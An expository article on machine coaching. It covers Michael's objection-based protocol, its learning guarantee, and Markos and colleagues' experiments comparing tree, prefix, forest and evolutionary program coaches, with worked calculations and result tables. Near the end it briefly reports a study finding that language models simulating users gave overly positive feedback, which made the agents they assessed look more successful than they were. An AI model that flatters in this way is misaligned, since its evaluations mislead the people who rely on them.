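| Objection | When the coach makes it | Example | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | The learner uses a rule that the coach doesn't hold | "Black and white implies not flying" | Removes the rule |
| Superfluous | The learner lists a rule that plays no part in any of its arguments | The penguin rule, listed for a sparrow | Removes the rule |
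| Incomplete | The learner omits a rule that the coach would use and that the learner could apply at once | No rule listed for a sparrow | Adds the missing rule |
| Indefensible | The coach has a counterargument that none of the coach's own accepted arguments can defeat | "It flies because it is a bird", said of a penguin | Adds the counterargument |

The coach replies "no advice" if none of these objections applies. The objections can overlap. For example, when the learner says that a penguin flies, the coach could also call the answer incomplete, because it omits the penguin rule. The learner receives the same rule either way.

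This protocol is quite demanding. If the coach also believed that living in Antarctica implies not flying, the learner would have to list both rules for a penguin in Antarctica. Giving only the penguin rule would lead to the right decision, but the coach would still object.

### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 4.3 in Michael's paper states that an efficient conformant learner exists for coaches who follow this protocol, if the priority relation puts their rules in a linear order. The learner can succeed with randomly drawn inputs alone, without choosing any itself. Michael sketches the proof by describing the algorithm:

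1. Start with no rules.
2. Draw an input at random, compute the grounded model, and report its rules.
3. If the coach calls a rule unrecognised or superfluous, remove it. If the coach supplies a missing rule or a counterargument, add it with priority over existing rules that conflict with it.
4. Stop when the coach has given no advice for m rounds in a row, and return the current rules.

The coach never objects that one of this learner's rules is unrecognised or superfluous, because the learner gets all its rules from the coach and reports only those that appear in its accepted arguments. These two objections would matter for a machine that started with other rules, such as the phone assistant or a system that had already learned rules from text.

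The linear order on the coach's rules prevents the learner from switching endlessly between two decisions. Suppose a coach believes that a spouse's call may interrupt and that nothing may interrupt a talk, but ranks neither rule above the other. If the spouse calls during a talk, the coach accepts neither argument, so the learner should abstain. But the learner always ranks the latest advice highest. If it lets the call through, the coach objects with the rule about talks, so the learner blocks the call the next time. The coach then objects with the rule about spouses, and the cycle can repeat.

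#### How many silent rounds are enough

Take one fixed hypothesis that is not good enough, because the coach would object to more than a fraction ε of its answers. The probability that it gets through m independent rounds without an objection is less than (1 − ε)^m. To keep this at or below δ, the learner needs

m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so 59 silent rounds are enough. They lower the bound on the probability to 4.8%.

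However, every piece of advice produces a new hypothesis, and each hypothesis has its own chance of passing by luck. If there are at most K hypotheses, the learner can allow each a failure probability of δ/K, which keeps the total within δ. For K = 100, m rises from 59 to 149. The learner can't choose K at the start because it doesn't know how many rules the coach has. A standard solution is to require more silent rounds from each new hypothesis than from the one before.

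A full proof must also bound the total number of objections, which is harder because good advice can undo an earlier correction. Suppose the learner has both rules about flying, and the coach also believes that feathers imply flying but that the penguin rule outranks this. The learner is shown a feathered sparrow and correctly predicts that it flies because it is a bird. The coach calls this explanation incomplete and supplies the feathers rule, which the learner places above the penguin rule. The learner will now predict that a feathered penguin flies, and the coach will have to repeat the penguin rule.

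In the worst case, the number of these repetitions grows exponentially with the number of rules. If the coach has ten rules, each with a single condition of its own, and their conclusions alternate between yes and no from the lowest priority to the highest, the coach may have to make 231 objections when the inputs arrive in the worst order. With 20 rules, the number is 28,655. Randomly drawn inputs are unlikely to arrive in such an order, but a full proof must either show that this holds for every distribution or use a more careful way of ranking new rules. The published sketch does neither.

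### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is relative to the coach. A coach who never objects makes every hypothesis perfectly conformant, and one with mistaken beliefs will pass them on. Michael accepts this and expects coaching to replace biases from training data with ones closer to the user's own. That may be acceptable for the phone assistant, which is supposed to follow its user's preferences. The coach's biases are a more serious problem when copying a trained agent, because a coach who misunderstands the agent's behavior could be completely satisfied with a copy that misrepresents it. Michael recommends coaching mainly for repetitive everyday tasks where preferences are personal and mistakes don't have critical consequences.

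The theory also assumes a consistent coach, whose feedback function always gives the same reply to the same input and output, and whose rules stay fixed throughout training. Markos and colleagues doubt that people would behave this way in a long experiment. People might get tired, adapt to the experiment without noticing, or suppress their natural reactions to follow a policy that someone else had given them. There might not even be a set of rules that agrees with all of a person's advice. A poor result could then be due to the coaching method, the limits of the rule language, or the way people think, and the experiment couldn't show which.

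Another assumption is that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution, whatever the learner does. In CartPole, each correction could change which states the learner reaches, so a run of silent rounds on the old states would be weak evidence about the new ones. Michael lists the effects of a machine's predictions on its surroundings as a topic for future work.

### Is objecting easy?

Machine coaching takes much more work than labelling. The coach has to read an explanation, judge its reasons as well as its conclusion, and reply with a usable rule. Rounds without an objection take work too, because with ε and δ both at 0.05, the coach must check and accept at least 59 explanations in a row before training can stop.

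Michael replies that objecting to a particular mistake is easier than writing out a complete policy. The slides for Michael's 2019 talk, *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching*, compare three ways of dividing the work between human and machine. In supervised learning, the human labels examples and the machine does most of the work. In programming, the human does most of it by writing out the rules. In coaching, the human only has to recognise mistakes in the machine's rules, so the human and the machine share a smaller amount of work. The ERCIM News article adds that the coach's counterarguments only have to be good enough for the situation at hand, not the best possible.

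The psychological support for this comes mainly from research on how people argue. Michael quotes the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote that people are "biased and lazy when they produce arguments" alone, but "objective and demanding when they evaluate others' arguments" in a dialogue. This is good support for the idea that a coach will notice a bad explanation, but weaker support for the idea that the coach will then produce a good rule, since Mercier says people are bad at producing arguments. For example, a coach who notices that the penguin answer is wrong might reply with another bad rule, that black-and-white birds can't fly.

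The coach also has to express the rule in a form that the machine can use. Ioannou and Michael, in *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice*, describe a program that turns English sentences into logical rules and can itself be coached. In their example, a driver tells a car to "engage" the lights when the road is wet. The car doesn't know the word, so the driver explains that it means "activate". In the demonstration, however, a hypothetical expert in language and logic writes the translation rules, and the program handles only simple sentences without negation, so it couldn't translate "penguins do not fly". Current language models could probably translate such sentences much more flexibly, but the coach would still have to check that the rule meant what they intended.

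The coach can do less work by letting the learner make many decisions on its own and reviewing some of them later. Michael suggests that when mistakes can be detected objectively, the coach could examine only the reasons for incorrect decisions. This would save a lot of reading, but the coach would miss correct decisions made for bad reasons. The calculation of 59 silent rounds would also no longer apply, because it requires randomly drawn inputs.

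There is little direct evidence about how much effort coaching takes. In *Machine Coaching*, Michael hypothesizes that this kind of advice suits human thinking, and suggests testing this with questionnaires, reaction times, eye movements, heart rate or pupil size. Tsiraki attempted something similar in a master's thesis that Michael supervised, *The effect of argumentation on cognitive functions at human-machine interaction* (2022). The 258 participants answered probability quizzes, and a simulated machine then showed them the correct answers with explanations. One group had to explain their own answers before seeing the machine's, another did so afterwards, and a control group gave no explanations.

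To measure mental effort, Tsiraki asked participants to press the space bar whenever they heard the letter D while rating their confidence. If explaining had left them less attention, they should have responded more slowly or missed more letters. Success rates did not differ significantly: 26.1% in the control group, 25.8% for those who explained first and 28.5% for those who explained afterwards. This isn't good evidence that explaining is easy, because many participants never responded to the sounds and the test took place after they had typed their explanations. Tsiraki concluded that the measurement was ineffective. The task also differed from coaching, since participants were defending their own answers instead of correcting a machine's rules.

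Tsiraki also found that participants in the control group changed about 16% of their answers after seeing the machine's, while those who had to give explanations changed none of their 1,548, even though most of those answers were wrong. A result this uniform needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that people may hold on to an answer once they have argued for it. If so, a coach who had given a bad rule might be slow to withdraw it.

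Related work provides some evidence that people like giving advice. *Limeade from AI explanations to advice taking* describes a system that let users advise a scientific-paper recommender. In a user study, the system significantly increased people's satisfaction, trust and sense of control, but people can enjoy having control over a system and still find it tiring to use. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* argues that experts should find arguments natural because people use them in everyday life, but it is a position paper and offers this as a belief.

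Markos and colleagues expect responding to mistakes to take only slightly more effort than labelling, but they list whether people will find coaching mentally easy as an open question. Their experiments couldn't test this because they used programs as coaches.

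## How a program finds advice to give

A human coach in these experiments would have had to write rules in formal logic, which few people can do fluently. Markos and colleagues used 132 target policies with 500 situations each, so a person coaching all of them once would have had to check 66,000 decisions. A program can do this work without getting tired, and the experimenters can give it examples from a target policy they know.

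The programs never saw the target's rules, because human coaches usually can't state their own. The task is easier in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where a simulated adviser starts with a full set of rules and passes them on to an agent that starts with none. That adviser only has to look up the right rule, while a proxy coach has to construct one from examples.

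### What the coach knows

Each situation in the coaching experiments consists of 20 facts that can each be true or false, which gives 1,048,576 possible situations. For each target, Markos and colleagues drew 1,000 situations at random, labelled them with the target's decisions, and dropped any on which the target abstained. The coach got 70% of the rest, so it had at most 700 examples, or about one for every 1,500 possible situations.

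The 500 situations used for coaching were a separate sample without labels, so the coach doesn't know the right answer to the case it is discussing. Three of the four coaches deal with this by fitting a model to the examples before coaching starts and trusting its predictions. They then go through the situations as follows:

1. Get the learner's decision and the rule behind it.
2. Compute the model's decision for the same situation.
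3. If the decisions match, say nothing.
4. If they differ, or if the learner abstains, turn the model's reasons into a rule and give it to the learner.

Step 3 makes these coaches less demanding than the one in Michael's theory, because they accept any decision that matches the model's, whatever the reason. The programs only supply missing rules and counterarguments, and never have the learner remove a rule.

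### Two kinds of advice from one tree

The first two coaches build a single decision tree with ID3, a standard algorithm. Suppose the tree contains the branch below, and the examples are labelled "output" for yes and "not output" for no. The numbers are invented for illustration.

```
                            no    yes
all examples                40     60
  a                         30     33
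    a, not b                28     13
      a, not b, not c       24      3    leaf: not output
      a, not b, c            4     10    leaf: output
```

The learner now faces a situation where a is true and b and c are false. It answers yes and gives the rule "a implies output". The situation leads to the leaf with 24 negative and 3 positive examples, so the tree answers no and the coach objects.

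The full-path coach returns every condition on the way to the leaf, which here gives the rule "a, not b, not c implies not output". This rule is right on 24 of the 27 examples it covers, or 89%. Full paths tend to be accurate on the examples because the algorithm would otherwise have kept splitting, but each one applies to few situations.

The prefix coach looks for a shorter rule by cutting the path off early. It takes the shortest version that is more specific than the rule the learner used and still gives the same answer if the tree stops there. Stopping at "a" fails both tests, because the learner has already used that condition and the majority there is yes, by 33 to 30. Stopping at "a, not b" passes both, so the advice is "a, not b implies not output". This rule is right on 28 of the 41 examples it covers, or 68%.

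What the learner gains depends on the rules it already has. This table gives its results on all 100 examples:

| Learner's rules | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a implies output" only | 33 | 30 | 37 |
| The same, plus full-path advice | 54 | 9 | 37 |
| The same, plus prefix advice | 48 | 15 | 37 |
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Full-path advice only | 24 | 3 | 73 |
| Prefix advice only | 28 | 13 | 59 |

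A learner that already has a rule for *a* gets no extra coverage from either kind of advice, so the more accurate rule is better. A learner with no rules gets 14 more decisions from the prefix, but ten of them are wrong in this example because the neighbouring leaf has the opposite label. Where most of the surrounding leaves agree, a prefix can replace several full paths with little loss of accuracy.

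The prefix coach is also the only one of the four that uses the learner's explanation to choose its advice. Machine coaching is supposed to be an exchange of explanations, so the prefix coach matches the theory most closely, even though its advice is less accurate.

### Why a full path can't contradict its own tree

According to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), every situation fits exactly one path through a decision tree, because any two paths contain at least one pair of incompatible conditions. The conditions on a full path also guarantee the decision at its leaf.

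Suppose a learner starts with no rules and gets all its advice from one full-path coach whose tree stays the same. Each rule is then a complete path through that tree. A rule applies only to situations that follow its path, so it gives the same decision as the tree. No other rule can apply, because each situation follows only one path. The learner therefore either agrees with the tree or abstains.

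Priorities therefore never matter for this learner, and new advice never undoes an earlier correction. The coach gives at most one piece of advice for each leaf. It gives advice only when the learner abstains, so the learner in the worked example must have got "a implies output" from somewhere else.

The rules don't contradict each other mainly because they all come from the same tree. Markos and colleagues attribute this to how narrow the advice is, which also helps, but even a very long path from one tree can contradict another tree.

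The guarantee applies only to the coach's tree. If the tree is wrong about the target policy, the learner copies the error. In the example, full-path advice is wrong on three of the 27 examples it covers, and the learner cannot find this out from this coach.

#### Shorter rules that conflict

A prefix stops at a point from which the tree can still reach different leaves, so a rule made from it can be wrong in some cases. For example, the rule "a, not b implies not output" also applies when c is true, where the tree outputs yes. When such a case comes up, the coach can correct the advice by adding "a, not b, c implies output" above the old rule.

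New advice can also override correct earlier advice. Suppose a learner's only rule is "a, not b implies not output", so it abstains when a and b are both true. The examples there are 2 negative and 20 positive, and suppose the tree ends in a leaf that gives yes. The shortest prefix with a yes majority is "a", or no conditions at all if the coach allows that. Either way, the new rule goes above the old one and overrides it. The learner now gets the original situation, where a is true and b is false, wrong, and the coach has to give the first piece of advice again.

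A path can be shortened safely by removing conditions as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the tree's decision, but none of the four coaches uses this method. Izza and colleagues discuss a textbook tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips a message. One path predicts that the person reads a message if it is short, continues an existing thread, and comes from a known author. The thread condition is unnecessary because the tree also predicts that the person reads short messages that start a new thread. The shortened rules can overlap, but they never conflict, since each one guarantees the tree's decision.

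Izza and colleagues give algorithms that find such rules in polynomial time. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a logic solver to find a largest set of conditions that can vary without affecting the decision. The remaining conditions form the rule. A coach that used either method would cover more situations than the full-path coach without contradicting its tree.

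### Advice from a forest

Each of the third coach's 20 trees learns from at most 70 examples. When the forest's decision differs from the learner's, the coach does the following:

1. Let all the trees vote on the situation.
2. Keep the trees that voted with the majority, and take the full path each one followed.
3. Count how many of the coach's examples each path applies to.
4. Give the path that applies to the fewest, choosing at random if there is a tie.

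Trees trained on so few examples tend to have short paths, which produce broad rules. Step 4 is meant to compensate by picking the most cautious rule available.

A path guarantees only its own tree's vote. Suppose that in a forest of three trees with one test each, the first votes yes if a is true, the second if b is true, and the third if c is true. When a and b are true and c is false, the forest decides yes by two votes to one, and the coach might give the advice "a implies output". But when only a is true, the forest decides no by two votes to one, and the learner's new rule still gives yes.

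The three trees can supply only six rules, each with a single condition, and the learner has to rank them. Whichever rule comes first will contradict the forest in a quarter of the situations it applies to, because the other two trees can outvote it. So the learner can never fully match this coach's decisions, however long training continues. Michael's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the coach's decisions come from a ranked list of rules.

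The coach could avoid the problem by giving conditions that determine the votes of more than half the trees. In the small forest, "a and b imply output" is enough, since two trees must then vote yes. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) calls such a set of conditions a majoritary reason. With 20 trees, the coach would have to combine conditions from 11 of them, so the rules could become very long, with arbitrarily many more conditions than the forest's decision requires. The shortest conditions that guarantee a forest's decision are harder to compute, and Takemura and colleagues list large forests as a difficulty for their method. The forest coach's use of a single path is understandable because it is simple, but it probably contributed to the coach's poorer results.

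### Searching for a rule by trial and error

The fourth coach tests possible rules on the examples in a process based on natural selection. The learner's current list of rules is the parent, and the coach makes several altered copies of it, called offspring. For each new situation, it goes through these steps:

1. Keep one copy unchanged.
2. If the learner answers no or abstains, make a copy with the added rule that this exact situation implies output. If the learner answers yes or abstains, make a copy with the added rule that it implies not output.
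3. Take the latest rule that the learner received. For each of its conditions, make a copy that receives the rule again with that condition left out.
4. Score every copy on all the examples.
5. Choose one copy to be the new learner.

Step 2 may contradict a correct answer, because the coach doesn't have the right answer to compare it with. A mistake does little harm until step 3 makes the rule more general, because a rule that lists all 20 facts applies to only one situation.

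The score, called fitness, compares each copy with its parent. For every example, the copy gains or loses a point according to how its decision has changed:

| Parent's decision | Copy is correct | Copy abstains | Copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Abstains | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Replacing a wrong decision with a correct one raises the fitness no more than replacing it with an abstention. This makes no difference in practice, because a new or broader rule always gives a decision where it applies. The fitness is therefore the number of examples that the copy newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong.

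In the tree example, adding "a, not b, not c implies not output" to a learner that has only "a implies output" corrects 24 examples and spoils 3, for a fitness of +21. Suppose this copy becomes the new learner, and in the next round the coach tries leaving out "not c". That corrects 4 more examples but spoils 10, for a fitness of −6. The search would reject this step, even though it produces the rule that the prefix coach recommends.

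The selection rule uses a threshold t. A copy is beneficial if its fitness is above t, neutral if it is between −t and t, and detrimental if it is below −t. If there are any beneficial copies, the coach picks copy i with probability

fᵢᵏ / Σⱼ fⱼᵏ

where f is the fitness and the sum covers all the beneficial copies. Markos and colleagues used t = 0 and k = 2, so two beneficial copies with fitness 10 and 5 have probabilities of 80% and 20%. If no copy is beneficial, the coach picks a neutral one at random, with equal probabilities. There is always at least one, because the unchanged copy has a fitness of zero.

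With so few examples, the coach has nothing to guide most of its early choices. A rule that lists all 20 facts is very unlikely to match any example, so its fitness is almost always zero. Removing a condition doubles the number of situations the rule applies to, but with ten conditions left it still applies to only one situation in 1,024, or fewer than one of the 700 examples on average. Until a rule gets roughly that short, removing a condition usually changes nothing that the coach can measure, so the coach chooses at random between shortening the rule, leaving it alone and starting a new one. If it starts a new rule too soon, the old one stays in the list and is nearly useless. This probably helps explain why the rules from this coach were several times longer than those from the forest.

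The coach keeps revising a piece of advice until the search moves on to a new rule, which is also when an epoch ends. This process involves little conversation, because the coach tries rules out on copies of the learner and keeps whatever works. A human coach couldn't test up to 23 versions of a learner on 700 examples before answering. The search tests whether a learner can improve through a series of small additions, but it is a poor imitation of how people give advice.

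### Why coach a learner when the tree is already readable?

Coaching with a single tree would seem pointless if the aim were to get a readable model. The experimenters have already fitted the tree to the target's decisions in the ordinary way, so they could read it instead of using it to train another model that may contradict it or abstain.

Markos and colleagues were testing the coaching protocol, not proposing a new way to extract rules. They describe the experiments as an "in vitro" assessment, a step between the theory and a study with human coaches. The tree takes the place of the coach's private rules in Michael's theory. The experimenters can read it to check how well the learner has matched its coach, but the learner receives only one piece of advice at a time.

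A list of rules can still be easier to use than the tree it came from. Izza and colleagues proved that a path can contain arbitrarily more conditions than its decision needs, and found unnecessary conditions even in trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. But turning a tree into better rules doesn't require a coach. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) extracted a rule from each path, used the training examples to generalise it, and then refined the whole collection. The final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases.

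So the objection holds for single-tree coaching as a method of distillation. It is weaker for the forest, because 20 trees and their votes are hard to read, and it doesn't apply to the search, which never builds a readable model of its own. Anyone proposing coaching to obtain rules from data would need to compare it with methods that learn prioritised rules directly. Markos and colleagues planned such a comparison, but these experiments don't include one.

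#### How well a program stands in for a person

Even as a test of the protocol, the experiments depend on how much the programs resemble human coaches. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) recommend simulated advisers for the early development of agents that learn from human advice, because human trials are expensive, slow and hard to repeat, and because people who take part more than once are influenced by what they learned before. But they also call simulated users "no replacement for actual humans".

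Bignold and colleagues adopt three principles for judging a simulated adviser. It should do nothing that a real user wouldn't, it should be able to do everything that a real user might, and it should vary as people do, including by making unusual mistakes. The proxy coaches do poorly on the second principle because they never object to a bad reason for a correct decision. The single-tree coaches do poorly on the third as well, because they always give the same advice for the same situation and explanation. They make mistakes because they have seen few examples, but a person's mistakes would also come from tiredness, confusion or a change of mind.

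*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that researchers have got different results with simulated advisers than with people. Markos and colleagues do not claim that their coaches fully simulate human ones, so their experiments are best read as showing what the protocol can do with a tireless and mostly consistent coach.

Someone repeating the experiments today might use a language model as the coach, since it could read explanations and reply in ordinary English. However, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that language models simulating users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than people did, which made the AI agents they worked with look more successful than they were. The paper compared 31 simulators with 451 people, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. An overly cooperative coach might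 accept explanations that a person would reject, and the learner would then complete its run of silent rounds too early.

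## How closely the coached rules matched, and at what cost

All four program coaches worked on the same 132 hidden rule sets, so their results can be compared. Markos and colleagues found that learners coached from a single decision tree matched the hidden rules in 93% of new situations on average, whether the coach gave full paths or shorter prefixes. The average was 84% with the forest coach and 80% with the evolutionary coach, which finds rules by trial and error.

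### The hidden rules and the test

A random generator built each target from *stacks*. A stack starts with one general rule, followed by more specific exceptions, then exceptions to those, and so on. Here is an invented target with two stacks, in which lower lines outrank higher ones:

```
bird             implies  flies
bird, penguin    implies  does not fly
bird, ostrich    implies  does not fly
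bat              implies  flies
bat, newborn     implies  does not fly
```

Consecutive rules with the same conclusion form a *batch*, and a change of conclusion is a *flip*. This target has five rules, four batches and three flips. The experimenters varied the number of rules, the number of flips, the batch size, the depth of the stacks and the number of conditions per rule. For each property, they made one group of 20 targets with high values and another with low values. Some targets belong to several groups, so the ten groups contain only 132 different targets.

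The evaluation set was the 30% of labelled situations held out from coaching, at most 300 for each target. The learner started with no rules.

The experimenters had dropped the situations on which the target abstained, so the evaluation doesn't measure whether the learner abstains where the target does. The 500 coaching situations could still include such cases, and a tree or forest outputs a decision for every situation. A learner could therefore acquire confident rules for cases on which the target abstains, without lowering its score.

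### Two yardsticks for one learner

Let N be the number of evaluation situations, p(x) the target's decision in situation x, and h(x) the learner's. Three shares describe the result:

- correct = (number of situations where h(x) = p(x)) / N
- wrong = (number where the learner decides but h(x) ≠ p(x)) / N
- abstaining = (number where the learner gives no decision) / N

The correct, wrong and abstaining shares add up to 1. Accuracy leaves out the abstentions, so it equals correct / (correct + wrong). Coverage is 1 − the abstaining share, and the correct share is coverage multiplied by accuracy. For example, a learner that gets 150 of 200 situations right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 20 has shares of 75%, 15% and 10%. Its coverage is 90% and its accuracy is 83%.

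*Target agreement*, which Markos and colleagues call "learning performance", means these three shares measured against the target. *Conformance* uses the same formulas but replaces p(x) with m(x), the decision of the coach's own model. A learner can have high conformance and poor target agreement if it faithfully copies a coach who is wrong.

The experiment scored conformance on decisions alone, which is less strict than the definition in Michael's theory. There, an approximately conformant learner rarely draws further advice, and the coach may object to its reasons as well as its decisions. However, the tree and forest coaches object only when the learner abstains or contradicts their model, so adding the wrong and abstaining shares gives the share of new situations that would draw more advice. This was about 4% for both single-tree coaches.

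### How well the learners matched the target

These are the average results on the evaluation set, with accuracy calculated from the average shares:

| Coach | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 93% | 3% (printed as 0) | 4% | 97% |
| Prefix | 93% | 6% | 1% | 94% |
| Forest | 84% | 13% | 3% | 87% |
| Evolutionary | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |

The share of wrong answers that Markos and colleagues print for the full-path coach can't be right, because the row adds up to only 97%. They also give a median of 2% and an upper quartile of 5% for the same share, so the mean must be at least 1.5% even after allowing for rounding. Their separate results for the ten groups of targets average about 94% correct, 3% wrong and 3% abstaining. The same calculation for the prefix coach comes within a percentage point of its printed row, so the full-path coach's true share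 of wrong answers is very probably 3%.

The full-path learner made about one wrong decision in 32 when compared with the hidden rules. Markos and colleagues describe its wrong decisions as "effectively zero" and its accuracy as effectively perfect, which is true when the learner is compared with the coach's tree.

A few difficult targets pull the averages down. With either single-tree coach, the median target had 96% correct decisions, while the average and the lower quartile were both 93%. The difficult targets were mostly those with few flips, where full-path learners scored 89%, and those with large batches, where they scored 88%. In every other group they scored 93% to 97%. Markos and colleagues had expected large batches to be difficult because they make a target more complex, but the result for few flips surprised them because those targets have a simpler structure. The forest coach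 did unexpectedly well on targets with many rules, scoring 91% against 83% for those with few rules.

These differences are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how evenly each target split its answers between yes and no, or how well a learner would have done by always giving the more common answer. An 80% score could show substantial learning if the target answers yes half the time, but none if it answers yes 90% of the time, since a learner that always answered yes would then score 90%. The comparison between coaches is safer because all four faced the same targets.

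On that comparison, the prefix coach's learners were correct no more often than the full-path coach's. They abstained three points less often and were wrong three points more often. Extra coverage need not bring extra correct answers, even with only two outcomes to choose from, because a broad rule can also override decisions that were previously right.

### Where the mistakes came from

A learner that gets the target wrong has either followed its coach into a mistake or departed from what the coach's model would have decided. This gives a simple bound:

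wrong against target ≤ wrong against coach + coach's own error rate

The bound holds for each target separately, and therefore for the averages too. The learner's error can be below the bound because mistakes sometimes cancel. When there are only two possible outcomes, a learner that contradicts a mistaken coach is right about the target. Suppose a learner decides in all of 100 situations and contradicts its coach in 10 of them. The coach is wrong in 5 situations, 2 of which are among those 10. The learner is then wrong in the 8 situations where it contradicts a correct coach and the 3 where it copies a mistaken one. That makes 11 errors, compared with a bound of 15 (10 + 5).

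The conformance scores on the evaluation set were as follows. The evolutionary coach has no model of its own to compare the learner with.

| Coach | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | 96% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Prefix | 96% | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| Forest | 86% | 10% | 3% | 90% |

The full-path learner never contradicted its tree, as expected, since its rules are complete paths through that tree. Its wrong decisions were therefore all mistakes the tree also made. The tree may also have been wrong in some of the situations where the learner abstained, so the tree's total error rate was between 3% and 7%.

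Prefix learners contradicted the tree in 3% of situations and the target in 6%. By the bound, the tree's own mistakes must account for at least three of those six percentage points, and shortening the paths for at most three. The two coaches fitted their trees to the same examples with the same algorithm, so a more accurate tree would have helped both.

With the forest coach, most of the learners' errors may instead have come from failing to follow a good model. The learners contradicted the forest in 10% of situations and the target in 13%, so the forest's mistakes again account for at least three points. If the learners' departures from the forest were unrelated to its mistakes, the forest would have been wrong only about 4% of the time, similar to the single tree. Failing to follow the forest would fit how this coach works, since it justifies a decision made by a vote with the path from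 just one tree. But the averages don't prove this explanation, because the forest and the learners may have been wrong in the same difficult situations. In that case, the forest was wrong more often than 4%.

For the evolutionary coach, the best clue is the difference between its own examples and new situations:

| Coach | Wrong on the coach's examples | Wrong on the evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
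| Full path | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix | 3% | 6% |
| Forest | 12% | 13% |
| Evolutionary | 6% | 19% |

The evolutionary coach overfitted, finding rules that matched its examples much better than they matched the target. It had tested thousands of small changes on the same examples, so some were bound to look useful by luck. Setting aside some examples to check each piece of advice might have helped. The forest coach's rules, by contrast, were about as inaccurate on the examples as on new situations. More examples alone probably wouldn't fix that if the trouble lies in how the coach turns votes into rules.

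For the single-tree coaches, target agreement and conformance were identical on the coach's examples, as happens when a tree keeps splitting until it classifies all its training examples correctly. The errors on the evaluation set came from parts of the tree that fitted the examples but not the hidden rules.

### What the advice cost

Markos and colleagues measured the length of coaching mainly in *epochs*, each ending when the coach has given one piece of advice. The lengths below are approximate readings from their plots.

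| Coach | Advice in the longest run | Length of each rule | Learned list compared with target | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full path | just over 70 | grows during coaching | fewer rules | one tree |
| Prefix | just over 40 | grows during coaching | fewer rules | one tree |
| Forest | just over 140 | short, stays about the same | more rules | 20 small trees |
| Evolutionary | just over 60 | several times the forest's | more rules | by far the most |

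The prefix coach did best by this measure. Each of its rules covers more situations, so it gives advice less often and leaves the learner with a shorter list of rules. Both single-tree coaches also gave advice less often as coaching went on, and their later rules were more specific. This is a good sign because it suggests that the early advice dealt with common cases and the later advice with exceptions.

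With the forest coach, the rules stayed short and objections didn't become rare as quickly. Markos and colleagues suggest that each new rule introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. This would explain why the forest coach gave twice as much advice as the full-path coach but produced a less accurate learner.

The number for the evolutionary coach is misleadingly low, because even its longest run, of about 60 epochs, used an average of eight situations per piece of advice. The coach also tests altered learners repeatedly, which takes as many as eight million decisions for a single target. The tree and forest coaches fit their models once and then make two decisions per situation, one from the model and one from the learner. Markos and colleagues give no running times, but report that the evolutionary coach was the slowest.

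The rule lists are longer than they need to be. Whenever the coach drops a condition from a rule, the shorter version goes above the original, which stays in the list. The original can no longer affect any decision, because the shorter rule applies wherever it does and gives the same answer. Deleting these redundant rules would make the list easier to read without changing its behaviour.

The size comparison also counts rules, not the conditions in them. A learner with ten rules of eight conditions each counts as half the size of a target with 20 rules of two conditions each, although it has twice as many conditions to read. Some of the target's rules may also hardly matter. A rule with ten conditions applies so rarely that a learner can leave it out with almost no effect on its score. The short lists from the single-tree coaches are encouraging, but they don't show that the learner found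 a simpler way to express everything the target does.

### Why 10 to 20 pieces of advice often suffice

Markos and colleagues judged from curves of the learners' average scores after each piece of advice that around 10 to 20 pieces seemed to be enough for "relatively high performance". They didn't set a threshold for what counted as high.

The curves can mislead because the runs have different lengths. A target that needs only eight pieces of advice drops out of the average when its run ends. Markos and colleagues relied only on the part of each curve where at least half of the targets were still contributing. This cut-off keeps a handful of unusual targets from determining the result, but the average can still shift as runs finish. Suppose that 40 of 100 targets finish early with 98% correct, and the other 60 have reached 85% after 15 pieces of advice. The curve would show 85%, although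 the average over all 100 is about 90%. If the early finishers had scored lower than the rest, the curve would be too high instead. Carrying each finished run's last score forward would avoid the problem.

The figure also leaves out the coach's own training, which used up to 700 labelled examples, and its checking of every decision between objections. So "10 to 20 pieces of advice" can't be compared with the number of labels an ordinary learning algorithm needs. It is more relevant to a human coach who already knows the task.

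#### How abstentions fall

For the full-path coach, a short calculation shows why the first few rules do so much. Each piece of advice covers exactly one leaf of the tree. The learner abstains on a new situation only if no earlier situation has reached the same leaf. If a leaf receives a share p of all situations, the probability that m independent situations all miss it is (1 − p)^m. The next situation then lands there with probability p. Adding this up over all the leaves gives

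expected abstention after m situations = Σ p(1 − p)^m

Take a tree whose four leaves receive 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of situations. After ten situations, the result is as follows:

| Share of situations | Chance that the leaf is still uncovered | Expected abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 12.5% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
| 12.5% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
| Total | | 8.0% |

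By then, the learner will have received an average of 3.4 pieces of advice. Its first rule covers an average of 34% of all situations, because the first situation is most likely to come from a large leaf. The small leaves take longer to cover. Expected abstention falls to 1.8% after 20 situations and 0.5% after 30.

The formula requires situations drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a tree that doesn't change and a learner that starts with no rules. The coaching experiments met these conditions, but a copy that controls a robot or a game would not. The formula also doesn't measure whether the tree is right.

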